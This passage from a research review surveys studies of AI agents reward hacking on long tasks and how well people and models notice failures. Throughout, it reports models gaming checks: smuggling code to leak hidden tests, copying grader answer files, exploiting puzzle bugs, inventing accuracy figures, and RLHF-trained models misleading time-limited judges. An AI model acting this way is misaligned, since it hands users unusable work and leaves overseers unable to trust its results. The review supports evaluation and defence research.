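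The researchers put each task through proposal review, automated checks and, typically, three trial runs whose records they read. They also told agents to look for ways to pass without doing the work, and found and fixed 12 exploits before release. Many tasks have their own safeguards against cheating. For example, the Kubernetes checker verifies that nobody has replaced the program that runs the tests, and the checker for a decompression task removes existing decompression software from the machine.

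Some failures can be found only by an agent that uses the finished product as a person would. One copy of the chat application Slack passed its automated tests, but a checking agent that opened it in a browser couldn't get past the registration window. A single run of the benchmark can cost hundreds of dollars, and a complete round costs tens of thousands. Desai and colleagues still describe their controls as tripwires, which make cheating harder without ruling it out, and they repeat the search for exploits as agents change.

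The researchers found no successful exploits, but they could count only those they recognised. An exploit that fooled both the checker and the judge would appear in the data as an honest success. Desai and colleagues therefore call their rates lower bounds, and note that the audit can't measure silent fitting to the visible tests. SpecBench is designed to expose that kind of failure, so the two results are compatible. SWE-Marathon shows that a determined team can catch many blatant exploits even in very long tasks. A company that relies on its ordinary tests has much weaker protection, and a program like the faulty database might reach customers before anyone used its features together.

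### How METR's estimate depends on counting cheating

How evaluators treat cheating can also determine how capable a model appears. METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

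METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, because most of the tasks take people much less time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the tasks as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

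One set of runs can produce such different answers because the success rate depends on how researchers count cheating. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in six and cheats in ten. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the researchers exclude the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 50% horizon is therefore below 16 hours under the first two rules and above 16 hours under the third.

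None of these rules shows whether the model can do the task honestly, which is what the researchers want to know. Counting cheating as failure correctly records that the model didn't do the job as instructed, but the model might have managed it honestly. Counting it as success treats an answer obtained by cheating as evidence of skill. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The model must have cheated in every attempt at those tasks.

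METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far beyond its strongest competitors at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR also believes that how often a model cheats can depend on the wording of the task and the prompts around it, not only on the model.

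A reader can't interpret a success rate on long tasks without knowing how the researchers looked for cheating and how they counted it. An evaluator who misses a shortcut counts it as a success. If METR had failed to recognise the cheating, its usual method would have given a horizon of over 270 hours, and the effect of misspecified tests would have looked like a breakthrough in ability.

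## Experiments in which the honest solution gets harder

In SpecBench, the gap between visible and hidden test results grew with program size, but larger programs also had fewer visible tests per line of code. A cleaner design keeps the shortcut the same and makes only the honest solution longer or harder. For example, copying an answer file takes two commands whether the log the agent is supposed to read has a thousand lines or a million. If the same agent cheats more often with the longer log, a difference in capability can't be the reason.

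### Thirteen models on standard and hard tasks

Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* uses this design for agents with a command line and a Python interpreter. It has four families of tasks, each with six steps: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from scattered files. In one step, the agent gets a 50-megabyte log and has to list the requests that meet certain conditions. The honest solution takes about eight tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's o3 made two, because it found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them.

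Every step has a standard and a hard variant. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard variants and 23 on the hard ones. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, seven of which appear here:

| Model | Standard | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
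| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Mean of all 13 models | 4.6% | 9.2% |

The mean exploit rate doubled from standard to hard tasks, but the model mattered more than the task variant. DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited standard tasks more than three times as often as DeepSeek-V3 exploited hard ones.

The rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not statistically significant by itself, and neither are the other rises from near zero. Thaman doesn't report separate tests for the larger rises. The evidence from all the models together is much stronger (p < 0.0001). If difficulty made no difference and each rate were equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would rise only about once in 8,000 experiments. That calculation treats the models as independent, but they all attempted the same tasks, so a few hard variants with unusually tempting shortcuts could have raised every rate.

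The samples are also small. With ten instances of each family and six steps per instance, a model has at most about 60 separately scored runs per family. One exploit in 60 runs is 1.7%, but the paper reports 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on the data pipeline. The stated sample sizes don't explain this figure, so the small rates are best read as a sign that exploits were rare, not as exact values.

### When the shortcut costs less than the work

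Thaman's explanation for the rise is that an agent exploits a task when the shortcut is simpler than any honest solution it can find. To illustrate how this could work with invented numbers, suppose an agent gets 100 points for passing and each tool call subtracts 2. A shortcut that takes two calls and passes 80% of the time is worth 80 − 4 = 76 points on average. On a standard task, the honest route takes 12 calls and passes 90% of the time, so it is worth 90 − 24 = 66 points. On a hard task, it takes 23 calls and passes 70% of the time, so it is worth 70 − 46 = 24.

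Training against cheating can be represented as a penalty on the shortcut:

| Penalty | Value of the shortcut | Choice on the standard task | Choice on the hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | Shortcut | Shortcut |
| 30 | 46 | Honest work | Shortcut |
| 60 | 16 | Honest work | Honest work |

A developer who tested the agent with a penalty of 30 only on standard tasks would conclude that it never cheats. Agents don't actually do this calculation, but reinforcement learning could make them behave as if they did. When an agent has a limited number of steps, the route that needs fewer steps succeeds more often, so training reinforces it more.

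Problem difficulty also seems to affect reward hacking during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on programming problems whose tests it could overwrite. Including easier problems reduced reward hacking, with or without a monitor to detect it.

The cost explanation makes two predictions. Hacking should increase when honest work becomes more expensive, and it should decrease when the shortcut does.

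### Puzzles with adjustable difficulty

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions on text versions of familiar puzzles. They planted a bug in the game's source code and a file containing the solution. Their software recorded whenever an agent used either one, so they didn't have to rely on a judge to recognise a hack afterwards.

Researchers made Wordle harder by cutting the guesses allowed from six to two, Tower of Hanoi by increasing the disks from three to seven, and the sliding 15-puzzle by shuffling it more. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played each game ten times at each of five difficulty levels, for 750 runs in total. The hack rate rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games, but not all. Each rate is based on only ten runs, so one run changes it by ten percentage points, and the exceptions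 may be noise.

In Tower of Hanoi, the bug that lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one saves more moves as the number of disks grows. An honest solution needs at least 7 moves in the easiest game, which has three disks, and 127 in the hardest, which has seven. The bug cuts these minimums to 5 and 13, saving 2 and 114 moves respectively.

A Wordle game with two guesses is shorter than one with six, but an honest player will usually lose it. The lower chance of winning honestly can therefore explain a rise in hacking in the two-guess version, while game length can't. In one two-guess game that the paper reproduces, the model read the source code and found that the program completes short guesses with letters from the secret word. It then planned to submit a single letter.

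To test the second prediction, Roth and colleagues kept the game the same and made the solution file harder to reach over six levels. At the easiest level, the instructions gave the agent the file's location. At the hardest, the researchers had encrypted the file and hidden it among decoys. The hack rate fell as the file became harder to reach. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 hacked in every run when they knew the location and never when they had to look for the file.

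A larger environment may therefore make hacking more likely by making the honest solution harder, or less likely by making the shortcut harder to find. Neither puzzle experiment varied both difficulties at once.

When three models played ten Wordle games in a row and remembered the earlier ones, they often needed several games to discover the solution file. After using it once, they almost always used it again. Someone who checked only the first few games might therefore see honest play and miss the repeated hacking later.

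### The jump at the fifth step

Thaman's benchmark also links steps into chains, in which each step needs the output of earlier ones. Exploit rates were low in chains of one or two steps and rose moderately up to four steps. They jumped to a mean of 8.1% at five steps, then levelled off or fell slightly in longer chains.

Thaman attributes the jump to agents losing the ability to check their own work. During the first four steps, an agent can inspect its output, for example by counting rows or confirming that a file has the right format. At the fifth step, the grader for the first time checks the work against something the agent can't see, such as a trained model's accuracy on hidden data. An agent that works honestly can't confirm that it will pass, so honest work becomes a less certain way to earn the reward.

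A longer chain could also raise the exploit rate simply by giving an agent more opportunities. If each step had an independent 2% chance of an exploit, the chance of at least one would be 7.8% in a four-step chain, 9.6% in a five-step chain and 13.2% in a seven-step chain. This rise is smooth, so it doesn't explain either the jump or the levelling off.

Chain length may still be part of the cause. Exploit rates showed a similar upward trend in chains of much smaller tasks, such as validating dates and counting functions in a program, most of which an agent can check for itself. The mean exploit rate in these chains was 2.3% at length five.

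There is too little data to settle the matter. Each of the 13 models attempted five chains of each length, for a total of 65 chains of length five. An exploit rate of 8.1% is about five of those chains, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 17%. Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing a short chain that has a hidden check at its second step with a long chain that has no hidden checks, but the benchmark includes neither.

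If agents hack rewards because they can no longer check their own work, a short task with a hidden standard could be riskier than a long one that the agent can check as it goes, and the number of steps would be a poor predictor of reward hacking.

### What else changed in the hard variants

The hard variants in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* required more work, but they also had tighter limits on time and memory, stricter formats, deliberately awkward inputs, more hidden checks and more decoys. A tight deadline might encourage shortcuts even when the honest solution hasn't become longer. Extra hidden checks might have the same effect as adding a fifth step to a chain.

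The decoys are a more serious problem for the design. Thaman says the available exploits stayed the same, but the paper's account of how to secure the environment lists decoys and cached answers among the things an agent might misuse. Adding decoys may therefore have given the software more opportunities to record an exploit. Changing these features one at a time could show which of them mattered.

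The hard variants also contained two to ten times as much data, but more data can make a task easier. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to build predictive models from tables in which a planted flaw could raise the public score. Their judges found reward hacking in 70.7% of runs with 100 rows of data, 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues think hacking fell because real patterns are easier to find in a larger dataset. This fits the explanation that agents hack more when the honest solution is harder, although by most measures a larger dataset makes a task larger.

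The decline didn't appear in a task where the training and test data shared the same users or devices. An agent there could look up a user's earlier results instead of predicting new ones, and this was the easiest way to get a high score at any dataset size. The comparison is somewhat confounded in the other tasks too, because the dataset's size changed the shortcut as well as the honest work. With 100 rows, the public test has only 20, so an agent can more easily raise its score by trial and error.

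### Newer models on realistic tasks

The models in Thaman's benchmark date from 2024 and 2025. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested newer ones on 89 realistic command-line tasks. They put each task's reference solution and tests in a folder called "admin" and recorded any access to those files. The table shows how often the agents accessed them under three of the five sets of instructions:

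| Model | No warning | General warning against unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues measured each task's difficulty by the average time models took to solve it honestly in the runs that forbade reading the folder. Forty tasks took up to five minutes, 27 took between five and fifteen, and the remaining 22 either took longer or no model solved them. Under the general warning, the five models' average hack rate was higher on harder tasks.

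This is weaker evidence about difficulty than an experiment with two versions of the same task would provide. The harder tasks here are different jobs, and some take longer only because the computer has to train a model or compile a program. Gemini 3.1 Pro also accounts for 52 of the 113 hacked runs under the general warning, so the average may not describe the other four models well.

The rates without a warning may overstate deliberate cheating. A note in the folder explained what the files were for, but the version printed in the paper did not forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. An agent might also open a file while exploring, and a long task gives it more time to explore.

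Half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of a run, so agents evidently don't always exhaust the honest options before they cheat. In *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), by contrast, models usually tried honestly at first and began looking for the answer when they got stuck. The difference may be that the admin folder was easy to find, while Gui had removed every copy of the answer from the environment.

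Gui tested eight models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, on 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects. Nearly every model searched for the missing answer, and the attempts clustered on the hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran separately as a baseline, had only one recorded action of this kind, an inspection of installed packages that Gui considered ordinary engineering.

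These results suggest that the link with difficulty persists in models from late 2026, but they don't measure it precisely. Gui estimated difficulty from how much the score varied between attempts, which is only a rough guide, and did not test whether the trend was statistically significant. The study also left out OpenAI's models because they were incompatible with its software.

How often models hack a task may depend more on who controls the scoring than on how difficult the task is. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) tested 17 models on 38 tasks without telling them to cheat. The models hacked 30.5% of runs on research pipelines but 2.9% of runs on more specific tasks. In one frequently hacked task, every model that attempted to certify a machine-learning model built its own evaluation and graded itself. Task structure explained much more of the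 variation in hacking than the choice of model. The opposite seems to hold in Thaman's benchmark, where results differ more between models than between the two difficulty levels.

*EvalSafetyGap* cautions against pooling rates from different test protocols, and results from Roth and colleagues show why. They tested four of their five models on ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the instructions so that no honest solution can pass, and the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. The same models cheated at most 2% of the time on EvilGenie. If models cheat more when the honest solution is harder, a high rate is expected when honest success is impossible. But the two benchmarks also offer different shortcuts, so the whole difference can't be attributed to difficulty.

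### Finding and preventing the exploits

Where a model's reasoning was visible, Thaman found that 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale, usually that the shortcut was a sensible way to save effort. Someone reading the reasoning could have noticed these exploits, but the other 28% had no such rationale. The paper doesn't compare this rate between the two levels of difficulty, so it is unclear whether exploits are harder to spot in harder tasks.

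The detection software may also have missed some exploits. Thaman manually checked 50 runs that it had not flagged and found no exploits. But a sample of 50 can't rule out exploits in about 6% of unflagged runs, which would be nearly as many as the software recorded.

Preventing the exploits looks more promising. Thaman moved the grader out of the agent's reach, removed unnecessary files, randomised intermediate outputs and verified each step. Each change alone reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to between 3.8% and 5.2%. All four together reduced it to 0.8%. The success rate fell from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

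This result fits the explanation that models cheat more when shortcuts take less effort than honest work, because the changes make shortcuts harder without adding much honest work. The changes also remove some shortcuts, so a lower rate does not mean that the models became less inclined to cheat. The result is an average over all models and tasks, so it does not show how well the protections work on the hard variants.

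### Why more exploits need not mean more damage

An exploit rate counts every run with an exploit equally, however much harm the exploit does. The run in which o3 copied the grader's answers produced a correct list, so a person who needed only that list would have lost nothing. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped training a model, invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file as the trained model. Anyone who relied on that work would have had nothing usable.

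Prasad and colleagues come closer to measuring the loss, because they tested each submitted model on data that the agent never saw. In their classification task, the median accuracy of hacked solutions was 25 percentage points lower on the unseen data than on the public test, while the median difference for other solutions was half a point. Because the task contained no real pattern to find, the 25-point gap measures false improvement rather than lost useful performance. A company that deployed such a model would discover the gap only by comparing its predictions with real outcomes.

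## Experiments on whether failures in hard tasks can be noticed

In the experiments with coding agents, researchers detected the agents' shortcuts with hidden tests, planted files and other checks prepared in advance. People who use an AI system at work usually have only its answer, perhaps a log of how it reached that answer, and limited time to decide whether to rely on it. Several studies have measured how often people and models accept wrong answers under such conditions, and what helps them do better.

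### Judges with a time limit

A model can raise its score by persuading the person who scores it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens when developers train a model on human approval. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that Christiano and colleagues used to train simulated robots. The study's language models had about seven billion parameters and are now very dated.

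In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read, so the judges could not read a whole passage. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

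The researchers used three training rewards, two for the questions and one for programs. One of the rewards for the questions was learned from people's judgements of similar answers, and the other from the general preferences of chatbot users. The third rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, because in a pilot study, judges had written only two or three simple tests themselves. The judges then evaluated outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

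| Task | Training reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Judges' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Judgements of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions | General user preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. After training with the first reward, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard.

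In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but 27% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also less readable, so judges had to rely more on their own tests. On the questions, the untrained model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence.

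A few seconds of video were enough to show that the boat was circling for points. Here, as with the simulated robot hand, looking at the output was less useful because the output had become more convincing. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check only a few examples could be misled in the same way.

### A dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the question-answering experiments and found serious problems. The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to determine the right answer. The code also never gave the story to the program that scored the answers.

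Honest work therefore could not succeed on most of the training questions, and persuasion was the only dependable way to raise the score. This setup is closer to ImpossibleBench, where no honest solution can pass the tests, than to ordinary training.

Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. With these changes, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. The researchers then put the missing-story problems back but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the score rose. The missing stories therefore explain why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but they can't fully explain the original decline in accuracy. The critique nonetheless attributes the hacking entirely to them.

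Wen and colleagues replied, in a response printed with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers shorten their training texts. They had withheld the story from the scoring program to imitate people who have no time to read it. This is a reasonable design for studying weak supervision, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention these choices.

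The criticism mainly affects the claim about how models come to mislead people. The critics did not repeat the human study, and its measurements still show that people with little time accept more wrong answers when the answers are more persuasive. The programming result is also less affected. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. A separate weakness of the programming result is that it depends on only ten judges.

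The study did not vary the difficulty of either task, so it cannot show whether judging gets worse with complexity. It changed the training while keeping the questions and time limits fixed, so the increase in errors comes from optimisation pressure.

### When help raises confidence more than accuracy

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a pilot study, compared problems of different difficulty. Participants trusted AI answers less as problems became harder, but not by enough. On the hardest problem in the last of three surveys, their reported confidence in being correct was 93.8%, while their accuracy was 47.8%. The sample is too small for the exact figures to be reliable, but people that confident have little reason to check again.

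In *Confirmation bias* (2025), evaluators knew that a model was usually but not always right. After researching its answers online, they became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. The study tested simple methods of *scalable oversight*, which means supervising a system more capable than its supervisors, and they gave no overall advantage. The paper also reanalysed more optimistic results from earlier work, in which human evaluators probably benefited from knowing things that the models did not. This benefit shrinks as models improve.

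A better display may also make people more confident without improving their judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people check the work of AI agents. The final interface listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human graders reported that AI-written summaries made them better at finding errors in mathematical proofs. They may have been right, but there is reason for caution because people in the other studies felt more certain without judging better.

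Average accuracy can hide the same problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing them the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. If the model were right on 60% of such questions (an invented figure), overall accuracy would rise by about 12.6 points. Most of that gain would come from people agreeing with the model when it was right, but a manager who saw only the average might conclude that they had become much better at supervising it.

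### What does help

Hearing both sides seems to help people who start out with the wrong belief. In one of the two studies in *Confirmation bias*, showing arguments for both answers improved accuracy where the model was wrong, though not overall. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) had AI systems debate ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expertise to judge. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The paper says the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the reported p-value of 1.0 gives no statistical support for that increase.

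Evidence on AI judges is mixed. That study found no benefit for weaker models, while *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit when the judge's verdicts serve as training rewards. It also describes earlier experiments with four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden backdoors in code. Debate did best at a fixed difference in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. This decline is an effect of capability and would occur even if the task stayed the same.

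Another approach is to split a hard judgement into smaller ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that this only helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and that experts may still disagree about some parts. Splitting the judgement can also miss failures in how the parts fit together. For example, the faulty database program in SpecBench would have passed a review that examined each feature separately.

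Access to the process can help more. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether an automatic auditor could find four kinds of flaw in research carried out by AI systems. The auditor did little better than chance when it had only the finished paper, but much better on all four flaws when it also had the logs and code. One flaw was running many experiments and reporting only those that came out well, which is easier to find with the logs because they include the discarded results. If this holds for other work, a company can make some failures much easier to notice by keeping records, without simplifying the task.

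### Long records and hard problems

Longer tasks produce longer records. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gave language models the records of failed agent runs and asked them to find the step that caused the failure, and the models did worse on longer records. In a sample of 50 failed runs, human annotators found 381 errors, or about eight per run, but only one per run was decisive. The agents later repaired 62% of the others, so a checker who reported every error would mostly report harmless ones. Because every run had failed, the models didn't have to decide whether anything was wrong, which is the harder part of noticing a failure in practice.

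*AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that models were somewhat worse at judging individual steps, and much worse at finding the first error, in the longest quarter of its agent runs. This may be because finding the first error requires judging every step up to it correctly. A checker that judges each step correctly 95% of the time would have a 77% chance of finding a first error at step 5, 36% at step 20, and 8% at step 50. One version of Gemini that reasoned before answering stayed relatively stable on long runs, so a more capable checker may offset some of the effect of length.

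Difficulty has a different effect from length. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), models checked answers to problems at four levels of difficulty. They rejected correct answers more often on harder problems, but the rate at which they caught wrong answers showed no clear trend. The models tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so their own mistakes caused false alarms. This is evidence against a general rule that errors in harder tasks are harder to notice, although frequent false alarms might lead people to ignore the checker.

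Some hard tasks are easy to check. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models that solve a kind of task well usually also check it well, but that checking was relatively easy for Sudoku and similar puzzles. Filling in a Sudoku grid can take a long search, while checking one only requires looking for repeated numbers. There is no comparable shortcut for checking the product of large matrices.

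*Hard2Verify* (2025) draws a more optimistic conclusion about advanced mathematics. Three leading models checked the steps of their own solutions, and each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when writing them. But if 70% of a model's steps are correct, a checker that approves every step will agree with the human experts 70% of the time. The result therefore shows that the models did better than automatic approval, but not that they would catch most errors.

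Human experts can find subtle failures in very hard work if they have enough time. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), about 30 expert referees examined 39 AI solutions to ten mathematical problems, with two or three assigned to each solution. They repeatedly found that the solutions explained routine steps in detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. An expert can go straight to the hardest step, while a reader who checked ten of a proof's 40 steps at random would find a single bad step only one time in four.

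Most work does not get this much attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in public AI projects between early 2024 and mid-2026. The amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%, while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. This suggests that reviewers are reading each line less closely, though comments are only a rough sign of attention. Comments also became rarer on code with no trace of AI use, so AI-written code can't directly explain the whole decline.

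### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A person who can't check a model's answer may still be able to notice a failure by asking the same question several times. If the model gives a different answer each time, most of those answers must be wrong. Whether this works on hard tasks depends on how models fail at them, and in particular on whether their wrong answers vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this in *The Hot Mess of AI*.

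They used a standard decomposition of error:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average output and the target. *Variance* is the average squared distance between individual outputs and that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it runs from 0, when a model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes cancel out on average. In these invented examples, the target is 10:

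| Outputs | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 6, 14, 8, 12 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 10, 14, 12, 16 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 14 | 36% |

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading models in mid-2025, and the Qwen3 family, whose models differ mainly in size. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI risk. The researchers usually collected at least 30 samples per question to estimate bias and variance.

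Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, in every task and model tested. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were more incoherent than those with less, although both groups were about equally accurate. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore can't explain the pattern. But a long chain of reasoning may be able to support more of the possible answers than a short one, and the pattern would then come from the questions rather than from a tendency of models to lose track of their reasoning.

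The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and often less coherent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the models learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

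### What repeated runs can reveal

Repeating a task can expose inconsistent errors but not a consistently wrong aim. If the target is 10 and four outputs are 6, 14, 8 and 12, someone who doesn't know the target can still see that something is wrong, but four outputs of 14 would look dependable. Averaging doesn't correct a consistent error either. When Hägele and colleagues combined up to 32 answers to each question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, and bias stayed the same.

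Reward hacking can appear as either kind of error, depending on how often it happens. Suppose that a hack leads to a visibly different result from honest work, and that each run has the same independent chance of containing one. The table shows how often five runs would disagree:

| Share of runs with the hack | Chance that five runs disagree |
|---|---|
| 5% | 23% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 41% |
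| 99% | 5% |
| 100% | 0% |

If training makes a rare hack more common, repeating the task and comparing the results becomes a better way to detect it at first, but eventually stops working. A hack can also produce the same result as honest work, as when o3 copied a correct list from the grader's files. Comparing results would not detect such a hack, however common it was.

Asking a different model may expose an error that one model makes consistently. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on general-knowledge questions, a model of the same size from another family detected errors as well as a much stronger model did. On questions that required recalling a fact without answer options, a stronger model did better. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models improve, which may make this approach less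 useful. Two models trained on the same faulty score could also learn the same hack.

Repetition is less practical for agents that act in the world than for models that answer questions. A company can't have an agent delete its customer records 30 times and compare the results, as it could with 30 answers to a question. It sees only one run, so it can't tell whether an error is consistent. It could repeat the task in a simulated copy of its systems, but an accurate copy gets harder to build as those systems connect to more outside ones.

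### Whether future failures will look like accidents

In a blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues call their results "a piece of evidence" that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals that nobody trained for. As an example, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry.

One difficulty with this inference is that error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise without accidents becoming more common. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3. Error-incoherence rises from 20% to 75%, but total error falls from 20 to 4, and the larger model makes fewer mistakes of both kinds.

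*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique published online, makes this objection using the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of that model's error is incoherent, yet it is extremely capable, and according to the critique there is no reason to conclude that it would not pursue harmful goals. The critique also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones.

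Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replied that people would be in a much better position with a model whose bias was that low. He also expects measured trends in errors to predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do. His first point is right if the bias is low in the situations that matter. But the researchers measured bias on questions with known answers, and a model that answers science questions correctly can still have harmful aims that such questions do not test.

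A commenter on the critique offered a better defence, arguing that a system that planned well but had the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction, so inconsistent failures are at least weak evidence against that combination of good planning and a wrong goal. The critic replied that a system that hides its goals would look well-intentioned while anyone was measuring it. Another commenter thought the link with task difficulty was obvious, since people and animals also make more mistakes on harder tasks, and difficulty does not make a system's goals worse.

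The researchers agreed with some of the criticism. One of them replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. The paper now uses "error-incoherence", and the blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

Another limitation is that the study did not train models on misspecified objectives. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks involved no meaningful misspecification. They divide bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and the training objective, and the gap between the training objective and the intended one. A more capable model can reduce its variance and the first gap towards zero, but the second gap remains. They worry that the second gap would then dominate the error, and conclude that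 research on reward hacking and misspecified goals becomes relatively more important.

In an invented example, the intended target is 10, but the training reward is highest at 14. Early in training, the model outputs 8, 20, 11 and 17. Their average is 14, so the squared bias is 16. The variance is 22.5, which is 58% of the total error of 38.5, and this share is the error-incoherence. After more training, every output is 14. The total error has fallen to 16, all of it from bias. Someone who judged the model by comparing its outputs with each other would trust it more than before, although its average is still 4 away from the target.

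## Studies of products in use: health care, social media and chatbots

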